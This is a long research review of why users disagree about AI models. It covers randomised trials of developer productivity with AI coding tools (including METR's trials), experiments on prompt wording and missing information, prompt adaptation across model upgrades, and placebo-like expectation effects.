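The evidence is strongest for differences between kinds of prompt, since they predict new votes and the largest are far beyond what chance could produce. Differences between languages and between age groups are probably real too, though nobody has shown how much of either comes from the subjects people ask about. The evidence for differences by politics or ethnicity is weak. Individual users surely differ to some extent, but there are too few 2023 votes to show how much, and the fact that five rankings cover nearly everyone doesn't mean there are five kinds of voter.

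Testers may disagree more between groups than within them. Magistral Medium was among the top few of HUMAINE's 28 models but came last in Moondra and colleagues' ranking of 52 Arena models, though both rankings put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Age can't account for much of the gap, since even the oldest HUMAINE participants placed Magistral no lower than tenth. The tasks are a more likely explanation. About 30% of Arena's prompts concerned programming and software, while only 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for technical help. HUMAINE's participants also had longer conversations, and they used the models through OpenRouter, where the same model can behave differently depending on the host. Finding the cause would take an experiment that changes one of these things at a time.

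## Trials of developers working with and without AI

Randomised trials can change one thing at a time. In software engineering, most of them vary whether developers may use AI at all, so they can't show whether one model is better than another. But they let us compare what users believe with what happened. The results conflict, as users' reviews do. In one well-known trial, programmers worked more than twice as fast with AI. In another, developers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had saved them time.

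### A web server, Google and three companies

The best-known early figure comes from GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of them. That group took 55.8% less time, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). *Vibe Coding*, a review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%, so the benefit could be anywhere from modest to very large.

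At Google, Paradis and colleagues gave 96 engineers a realistic C++ task, with three AI features switched on or off at random. The engineers with AI were 21% faster on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for skill and familiarity with the task.

The largest of these studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies randomly chose which developers got Copilot first. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The standard error was 10.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

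That is a wide interval for thousands of people, partly because many of them didn't use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the chosen developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. To estimate the effect on people who used Copilot, the researchers in essence divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If 40% of one group use a tool, nobody in the other does, and the first group completes 10% more work, the estimated effect on users is 25%. Dividing by 40% also multiplies any chance difference between the groups by 2.5. The interval is also wide because output was erratic, and in almost two-thirds of weeks a given Microsoft developer completed no pull requests.

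A developer who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each, which matches Google's figure. But a developer with AI might also split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues reply that each company's habits keep pull requests fairly stable in size.

### METR's trial in early 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this problem by having developers list their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

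The developers chose real bug fixes and features and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

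They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they had also looked slightly harder in the forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The formula compares tasks that developers expected to be equally long, and *e*^*β* − 1 gives the proportional change in time. The result was 19% more time with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

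Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while they believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers had some skill at forecasting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, because it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. This suggests that a user who says a model is better for one job than another may deserve more trust than one who says it makes her 20% faster.

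Programming times vary widely, which makes it less surprising that the developers didn't notice the slowdown. A rough calculation from METR's interval implies that about a third of jobs that typically take an hour will take less than 32 minutes or more than 111. A developer judging only from their own tasks would need about 400 of them, half done without AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. The participants averaged 15 tasks each, and none did the same task both with and without AI.

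Outside a trial, users may also overestimate the benefit by comparing the time they spent with the time the same program would have taken them by hand. Epoch AI made estimates of this kind for engineers using Codex and treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

*Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* summarizes a three-week trial at a large software company in which engineers came to rate AI tools as more useful and much more enjoyable, but company records showed no significant difference in code changes, pull requests or development time. However, only 75% of participants kept to their randomly assigned condition, which would tend to hide a real effect.

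### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other ten.

One likely reason is the developers' optimism, which may have led them to use AI when it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before. AI could be valuable on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes) thought he would have needed three more hours without AI.

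The size of the projects probably mattered too. Developers complained that the AI made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and remove. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

The last of the five reasons is that the model lacked knowledge nobody had written down. One developer explained that it didn't know it had to keep a particular line for the sake of older data. These projects also set high standards for tests, documentation and style. In preliminary work on some of the same projects, METR found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a feature but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the style rules. A user who only needed the feature to work might have been satisfied.

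The evidence counts against several more mundane explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models available at the time. They used AI in only three of the 54 recorded tasks where it wasn't allowed. They also hadn't misreported their hours, since the screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown.

The five reasons are much less certain than the slowdown itself. METR assigned AI at random, but not familiarity or project size, and the researchers warn that their subgroups were too small for firm conclusions.

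### Newer tools and missing volunteers

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

For the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. (METR writes these as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%". Michels and colleagues describe the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, but it went from 19% longer to 18% shorter.)

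Either result could be due to chance, since both intervals include zero. The change in the original group is harder to attribute to chance. If the two trials' estimates are independent, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by about 31% between the trials, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the developers had also had more practice with AI and may have submitted different kinds of task.

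METR thinks the new figures probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

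Trials can underestimate the time AI saves when developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25% of her total working time. If she withholds three of the five jobs that AI speeds up, the researchers will measure a saving of 14%. As AI improves, developers may hold back more of these jobs, so the measured saving could stay flat or fall while the real one grows.

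This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives reason for caution about their expectations. But developers in that trial were better at ranking tasks than at estimating the average benefit, and the second trial's data show a similar pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed those data and estimated an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD gave no intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger. A deliberately generous allowance for the missing tasks and people raised the overall estimate to 20%.

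Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI use by developer instead of by task. A developer who had to work entirely with or entirely without AI would have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger sample.

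### Other recent experiments

In late 2024, Borg and colleagues had programmers, almost all of them professionals, add a feature to a Java web application. The median time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI assistants than for those who didn't, and the estimated gain for habitual AI users was 55.9%. This phase was observational, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the programmers who used AI and those who didn't. In a second, randomised phase, new participants extended the resulting programs without AI. There was no significant difference in speed or code quality between participants who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited code written without AI. In this small application, then, there was no sign that the time saved with AI became extra work for the next programmer.

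Michels and colleagues also describe a January 2026 trial by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with a Python library. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about what they had just done.

A small test with robotics engineers was less favourable to AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that on the first day, developers using an agent finished only 3 of 12 assignments within the time limit and were no faster than their colleagues on any task. On two tasks, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while both without it finished. But on a documentation task that nobody finished, the agent users' work partly met the requirements and the others' did not. Each comparison had only two people on each side, so one slow engineer could account for much of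 the difference.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Work | Codebase | Developers | AI tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2022 | One web server | New | 95 freelancers | Copilot autocomplete | 56% less time |
| Three companies, 2022–23 | Everyday work | The companies' own | 4,867 employees, junior to senior | Copilot autocomplete | 26% more pull requests |
| Google, 2024 | One C++ task | Closer to a new project | 96 engineers | Autocomplete, smart paste, chat | 21% faster |
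| Java application, late 2024 (not randomised) | One feature | Small web application | Mostly professionals | Assistants such as Copilot and Cursor | 31% less median time |
| Open source, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | Large, old, very familiar | 16 experienced maintainers | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |
| Open source from August 2025, returning developers | Developers' own tasks | Developers' own projects | 10 of the same 16 | Newer tools, including agents | 18% less time |
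| Open source from August 2025, new recruits | Developers' own tasks | Often smaller and newer | 47 experienced contributors | Newer tools, including agents | 4% less time |

The tasks are a better explanation than the age of the tools for the gap between GitHub's trial and METR's first one. GitHub's programmers wrote a basic web server and could see the tests. Becker and colleagues point out that models had probably been trained on many similar programs. METR's developers were changing software that they understood better than any model did. They also got the worse result despite having newer and more capable models, although chatting with a model may waste time in ways that autocomplete does not.

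But the table can't show whether the size of the codebase, the developers' knowledge of it, their general experience or the projects' standards mattered most, because all of these varied together. The evidence on experience is also mixed. Less experienced developers gained more from AI at the three companies, while senior engineers gained more at Google.

Michels and colleagues suggest that AI saves developers time on new code but saves them less, or even slows them down, on mature codebases. They acknowledge that no study was designed to test this. METR's second trial doesn't support the idea. Its new recruits worked on more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was lower than the returning developers'. However, the difference could easily be chance, and the two groups also differed in other ways.

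Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same developers work on new and mature codebases, some familiar to them and some not, and randomly choosing when they may use AI in each. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would show whether the same kinds of work still benefit most.

The trials also measured different outcomes. A company that wants more finished changes may care about the number of pull requests, while a maintainer with one bug to fix cares how long it takes. Neither figure fully measures the value of the work. A comparison of times, for example, misses differences in quality, testing and documentation. Some developers in METR's second trial said their work differed in one or more of these ways depending on whether they could use AI.

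### How much developers differ

In METR's first trial, 75% of the developers appeared slower with AI and the rest appeared faster. Chance could produce this split, so it isn't strong evidence that AI suits some people and not others. With about 15 tasks each, developers' individual results would vary so much that even if AI slowed everyone down by exactly 19%, only about 70% would appear slower.

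Such results can depend on a single participant, as one of METR's subgroups shows. At first, only one developer appeared to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours. He worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. After publication, another developer said that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

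A trial can collect hundreds of tasks and still say little about developers in general. If the tasks are divided evenly, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

*τ*²/*J* + 4*σ*²/*N*

where *J* is the number of developers, *N* is the total number of tasks, *σ* measures how much the times of similar tasks vary, and *τ* measures how much AI's true effect differs between developers. Extra tasks from the same people shrink only the second term. If *τ* were 0.3, meaning that AI's effect typically differed by about 30% from one developer to another, 16 developers would leave an uncertainty of about 15 points either way, however many tasks they did.

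METR's main interval for its first trial treats the tasks as independent, so it mostly applies to the 16 developers in that trial. When the researchers allowed for differences between developers, they got similar or somewhat wider intervals. TFD's reanalysis of the second trial estimated an average saving of 7% and a largest individual saving of 25%. Luck probably inflated the 25% figure, although TFD's method reduces this problem. Developers probably differ in how much AI helps them, but these trials don't show by how much.

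### Comparing one AI tool with another

Knowing that AI saved a group 18% of its time doesn't help anyone choose between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Participants usually choose their own tools, so a trial could show no overall benefit from AI even if one model helped and another did harm. Comparing results from different trials doesn't show which model is better either, because the tasks and the people differ as well as the model.

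According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared two AI tools directly by having 20 experienced Copilot users solve tasks with both GitHub Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order. The agent helped people complete tasks they might not have managed otherwise, and it took less effort. Some of the researchers work for All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. Because the two tools also involve different ways of working with AI, the comparison can't show which underlying model is better.

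A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work without AI, with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, or with a choice of Haiku and the larger Sonnet and Opus models. Everyone with AI used it through GitHub Copilot, so the harness could not cause a difference between the two AI groups. The trial used hidden tests to score their work on 14 tasks in an application whose source code had never been online.

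The researchers also measured each person's coding knowledge, experience and skill with AI in advance, so they can test whether stronger models help some people more than others. Such a difference could explain why experienced users disagree about an upgrade. The researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt when given the pasted instructions. The remaining tasks are those where a person's contribution matters, so the trial will probably understate how much AI helps in jobs with plenty of easy work. The researchers registered the design in August 2026, before they had any results.

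## Experiments on how the prompt is written

The trial in India measures each person's skill with AI, and part of that skill may be knowing how to write a prompt. Two prompts for the same job can differ in trivial ways, such as a typo or an extra line break, or in content, such as how fully the user says what she wants. People also write differently once they have learned how a particular model responds. In experiments, trivial differences usually matter less than they did a few years ago, but content and practice with a model can still change which model looks better.

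### Typos, spacing and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 tasks, changing only formatting details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a label such as "Passage". In the worst case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open-weight model, varied by 76 points between formats that meant the same thing. The typical gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and for GPT-3.5 the median was 6.4. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two LLaMA models led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would put the other model ahead by at least two points.

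Some of this apparent sensitivity came from the marking. Many tests looked for an answer in one exact form, or compared the probabilities a model gave the listed options, so they could miss a correct answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that with such marking, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates. When a language model instead judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

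Results on individual questions still varied with the template. In a sample graded by people, only 73% of questions were either always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly across all 12 templates. The average barely moves because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, but a user who tries one question sees only the result for that question.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy three of the models lost from the most harmful change of each type.

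| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray spaces and quotation marks lowered the two commercial models' scores much less than the small Llama model's, but typos and missing words still lowered them. The figures probably overstate what a user would notice, because they show the worst of several changes and come from single runs, so they partly reflect bad luck. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, but step-by-step reasoning only reduced Claude's average loss across three kinds of damaged wording from 2.8 points to 2.4.

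Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One swap between two closely matched models counts as an altered ranking, so the figure makes the rankings seem less stable than they are.

Sensitivity to formatting has therefore probably fallen in the leading models, although the 2023 and 2026 tests are too different to show by how much. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a serious problem, but its most dramatic example is a 45-point gap in Llama 2, a 2023 model. A misplaced line break is now unlikely to explain why two experienced users disagree about Astra.

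### What the user leaves out

Missing information is a better explanation, at least for coding. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding sessions with the task descriptions in two versions of SWE-bench. It found that 88% of the real requests stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark's descriptions. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks, varying the information and the writing style separately while keeping the code and the correct solution the same.

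Cutting the descriptions down to what real users write lowered the success rate of seven recent models by an average of 6.4 points. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do raised the success rate by about 8 points, more than the five-point gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on the original bug reports. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised it by up to 7 points. Only about 5% of real requests contained this kind of information. The formality of the request had small effects that differed between models.

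So if one developer writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it" and another adds that the code should return an empty list, they may get different results from the same model on the same bug. The shorter requests also changed the models' ranking slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, but it had started within about a point of the two models it passed, so this could be luck.

The experiment tested only opening requests, whereas a real user can reply when the first fix is wrong. A vague request may also have several reasonable solutions even when the benchmark's tests accept only one, so some solutions counted as failures might have satisfied the person who wrote the request.

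### The same problems for four kinds of user

Information missing from a prompt can also determine which of two working answers a user prefers. Itzhak and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 short Python problems for four invented users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The beginner wants clear, detailed explanations, while the advanced developer wants brief, technical answers. As a control, the researchers also paraphrased the problems without adding anything about the user.

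Language models then compared pairs of answers from each user's point of view, judging seven qualities such as clarity, tone and mental effort. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won automatically. This table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
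| Neutral paraphrase | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

All four users had the same original prompts, so the difference between 9% and 88% comes from what they wanted in an answer. Two of them would have called GPT-5.1 a step backwards, but all four preferred it once their prompts were rewritten.

The likely reason is the models' default style. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 often gave only a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model they also tested against it, wrote long, tutorial-like answers. A beginner who doesn't ask for an explanation gets one only from the smaller model. GPT-5.1 can also explain when asked, and when the prompt asked for an explanation, its win rate against GPT-OSS-20B with the beginner rose from 3% to 77%. With the advanced developer, its win rate fell from 91% to 58%, presumably because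 the smaller model can also be brief when asked. The researchers don't describe GPT-4o's style, but a similar contrast would explain the table.

Some disagreements between users could therefore disappear if each user told the model what they wanted. Small changes to the prompt, such as adding the word "simple" to a request for a function, raised GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B with the beginner from 3% to 16%. Most of these prompts were shorter than the neutral paraphrases, so extra length can't explain the rise.

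The result mostly reflects presentation, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o both solved about 93% of the original problems. Counting every problem that both solved as a tie raises GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner only from 2% to 15%. Presentation should matter less on harder work, where one model often fails.

It is also uncertain whether real beginners would agree with the judges. GPT-5.1 was one of the judges, but removing its votes hardly changes the result (14% before the rewriting and 93% after it). The remaining judges could still share a taste that people don't have. Six graduate students compared a small sample of answers. They agreed with the language models 89% of the time on the original prompts but only 50% of the time on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with one another 40% of the time. The sample included just eight comparisons on rewritten prompts, too few to support or refute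 the judges. The students found the work exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longest answers. Real beginners may skim them too, and would then value long explanations less than the judges assumed.

### Splitting an upgrade into model and prompting

Unlike real users, the four invented users did not revise their prompts after seeing how a model responded. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured the effect of such revisions when OpenAI replaced its image generator DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the closest matches. They randomly assigned each person to one of the models without saying which.

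People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a scale of image similarity, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, and vice versa. They reran all the prompts at the same time so that an unannounced change to either service couldn't distort the comparison.

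If *Q* is the average similarity, the gain splits into two parts:

total gain = [*Q*(new model, old prompts) − *Q*(old model, old prompts)] + [*Q*(new model, new prompts) − *Q*(new model, old prompts)]

The first bracket changes only the model, and the second changes only the prompts. The results below use the old model with its own users' prompts as the baseline.

| Model | Prompts from DALL-E 2 users | Prompts from DALL-E 3 users |
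|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 (could be chance) |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

The better model accounts for 0.0084, or 51%, of the gain, and the better prompts for nearly all the rest. But the prompts helped only on the new model. Changing the prompts first and the model second would have attributed 0.0020 to the prompts and 0.0144 to the model. The extra detail in the prompts was useful because DALL-E 3 could act on it, so the gain from the prompts depended on both the model and the users.

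The estimate of "half" is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the reported significance level puts the prompting effect between 0.001 and 0.015, or anywhere from a small part of the gain to most of it. The study covers one upgrade, one kind of task and about 20 minutes of practice.

Automatic rewriting didn't substitute for the users' own adjustments. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, and this removed 58% of the gain. GPT-4 often added details that the user hadn't asked for, which is harmful when the aim is to copy a particular picture. Added details might do less harm, or even help, when the user just wants an attractive picture.

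### Reports from a model's first days

On release day, most people try a new model with prompts they learned to write for an old one, so they may see only part of the improvement. Suppose an old model completes 60% of a team's tasks with instructions the team has refined for months. The new model completes 57% with the same instructions and 70% after the team revises them. The team can truthfully report a small decline on the first day and a large improvement a month later, although the new model hasn't changed.

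Early testers may have had weeks to adjust to a model, so their reviews can be more favourable than those of people who first use it on release day, even if everyone has the same tasks and standards. Users can also copy each other's prompts, such as Peter Yang's standing instruction for GPT-6 Astra, so later reports may be more favourable too. Blind votes on sites like Arena don't avoid the problem, because both models receive the same prompt and the votes don't measure what a user could achieve by adapting to either model.

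Language models can respond badly to old prompts. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), warned that prompts tuned for other models might not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and inferred fewer unstated rules. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of leaving requirements unstated, using 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. When developers updated GPT-4o or Llama, the model was almost twice as likely to become much worse at meeting a requirement if the prompt didn't mention it. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A user who had relied on the old version to write skimmable answers without being asked would have noticed the model get worse.

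Writing down every requirement isn't a complete remedy, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. Prompting techniques can also become less useful with newer models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found that worked examples and instructions to reason step by step helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made GPT-4o's code worse. Qwen models continued to benefit from examples.

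Newer models also differ in which instructions suit them. *SEAGym* (2026) describes software that revised an agent's harness, including its instructions, for a particular model. The harness tuned for GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points but lowered the score of GLM, a Chinese model, by 7.3. The harness tuned for GLM raised GLM's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6.

However, a prompt or harness tuned for one model often helps others too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model and given to another helped in 31 of 49 cases and hurt in 16. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness tuned for GPT-5.3-Codex improved the results of all six other models tested. A plausible explanation for the mixed results, from *VERSE* (2026), is that fixes for errors many models make, such as mangling text in a command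 line, carry over, while fixes for one model's habits don't. A user moving to a new model could therefore keep the description of the task and the desired result, and test whether the warnings against the old model's bad habits still help.

These experiments transfer software-tuned instructions, so they don't show how much people gain by learning to use a new coding agent. Jahani's design could measure that if an evaluator randomly assigned developers to the old or new agent, gave them the same tasks and practice time, and saved their prompts. Running both sets of prompts on both agents would test the same four combinations of prompts and model as the image experiment. Long coding sessions are harder to replay than individual image prompts, because a developer's second message depends on what the agent did after the first. The evaluator could replay opening requests and standing instructions,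 but would miss whatever developers had learned about correcting an agent partway through a job.

Each prompt would also need several runs. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Han on hard coding tasks in which swapping the harness typically changed 13% of the results from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same set-up also flipped 13%.

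## Experiments on what users expect

Prompts, practice and luck can all change what a model produces, but two people may also disagree about the same output because they have different beliefs about where it came from. Researchers can measure this effect by changing only what they tell people about a system or text. In these experiments, the descriptions usually changed people's expectations, sometimes changed their later ratings, and rarely changed the quality of their work.

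### Help that didn't exist

The early experiments borrowed the idea of a placebo, a medical treatment with no active ingredient. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but no AI was involved. In one experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles believing that an AI was reading their stress levels through a webcam, and 40 believing that they had no help. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without it, but they solved about 61% in both conditions. Afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the AI, though the effect was smaller than beforehand (*r* = 0.45 compared with 0.64).

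In the team's other experiment, 255 people read about all three set-ups but were each assigned to only one. The webcam story had no significant effect on their expectations or later ratings. A simpler story, that the AI reacted to participants' mistakes, had a small effect on both expectations (*r* = 0.24) and later ratings (*r* = 0.17).

A newer study, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse and told them that AI was assisting it in two of the three rounds. The students' expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. But their speed, their accuracy and their ratings of workload and usability afterwards didn't differ significantly between rounds. In interviews, some still called the "AI" mouse smoother or faster. The sample was too small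 to rule out modest effects.

Lowering expectations may be harder than raising them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested 66 people on recognising letters and told half of them that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. That half still expected the AI to help them, and an online follow-up with 95 people found the same. People who have since had years of mixed experience with chatbots may be less hopeful.

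Belief can also change what people attempt. In an experiment described in HIIT's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, 27 people played a card game with a fake AI-controlled brain interface, and believing in it made them take more risks. Trust in a new model could be one reason people give it harder jobs than the old one.

### The same model under another description

A study of real language models comes closer to what happens at a release. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a page describing a model from the same family. The description was accurate for a third of the participants, too flattering for a third and too modest for the rest. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might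 have read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

Before starting the three tasks, people given a flattering description of their model rated it higher than people given a modest one. The gap was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.66 for intelligence. It narrowed after the tasks but didn't close. The researchers don't report whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

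However, the design probably makes the lasting effect look smaller than it was. A model can be oversold only if its family includes a better one, so two-thirds of the people given flattering descriptions were using the weakest model, and two-thirds of those given modest descriptions were using the strongest. If the first group still gave higher ratings at the end, it did so despite using worse models on average.

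The descriptions had no clear effect on the grades GPT-5 gave to the work people submitted. Using a model one level better raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations, while a description one level more flattering raised it by 0.14. A rough interval for the description's effect runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so a modest benefit is still possible. On the acronym task, people given flattering descriptions sent more and shorter messages, while those given modest ones built more on the model's suggestions. Some of this difference may have come from the models themselves, because a weak model needs more retries.

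The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Changes in people's ratings were closely related to whether they said the model had met their expectations (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), but not to the grades GPT-5 gave their work (−0.01 and 0.11). But saying that a model beat your expectations is almost the same as saying that your opinion of it rose. GPT-5's grades also agreed only weakly with human graders' (a correlation of 0.30), which could hide a real link between quality and ratings. A more direct test would compare how much the final ratings depended on the model described to people with how much they depended on the model people actually used.

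Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, gave everyone GPT-4o mini but presented it as two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Among 173 people who also saw energy labels, the 68 who chose the efficient three-star version were less satisfied (*r* = 0.26) and thought its quality was lower (*r* = 0.27). People chose the version themselves, so although this looks like an effect of the stars, those who picked the three-star version may have been less impressed by AI to begin with.

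### Labels on finished text

In the simplest experiments, people rate the same kind of text under different claimed authors. In *Human or machine?*, people gave translations 13.67 points out of 15 when they were labeled as a human translator's work and 12.35 when they were labeled as an AI's, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. (The reported statistics imply about 100 participants.) People also made more corrections to the translations labeled as an AI's.

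Other studies found smaller effects or none. Students in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* gave slightly lower ratings to exam questions labelled as ChatGPT's, but every average was between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7. They also rated the questions AI had actually written as more relevant than the human ones, so the label and the text had opposite effects. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested public policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages changed their views by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between labels, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it. People grading a text may look for faults that people thinking about a policy ignore.

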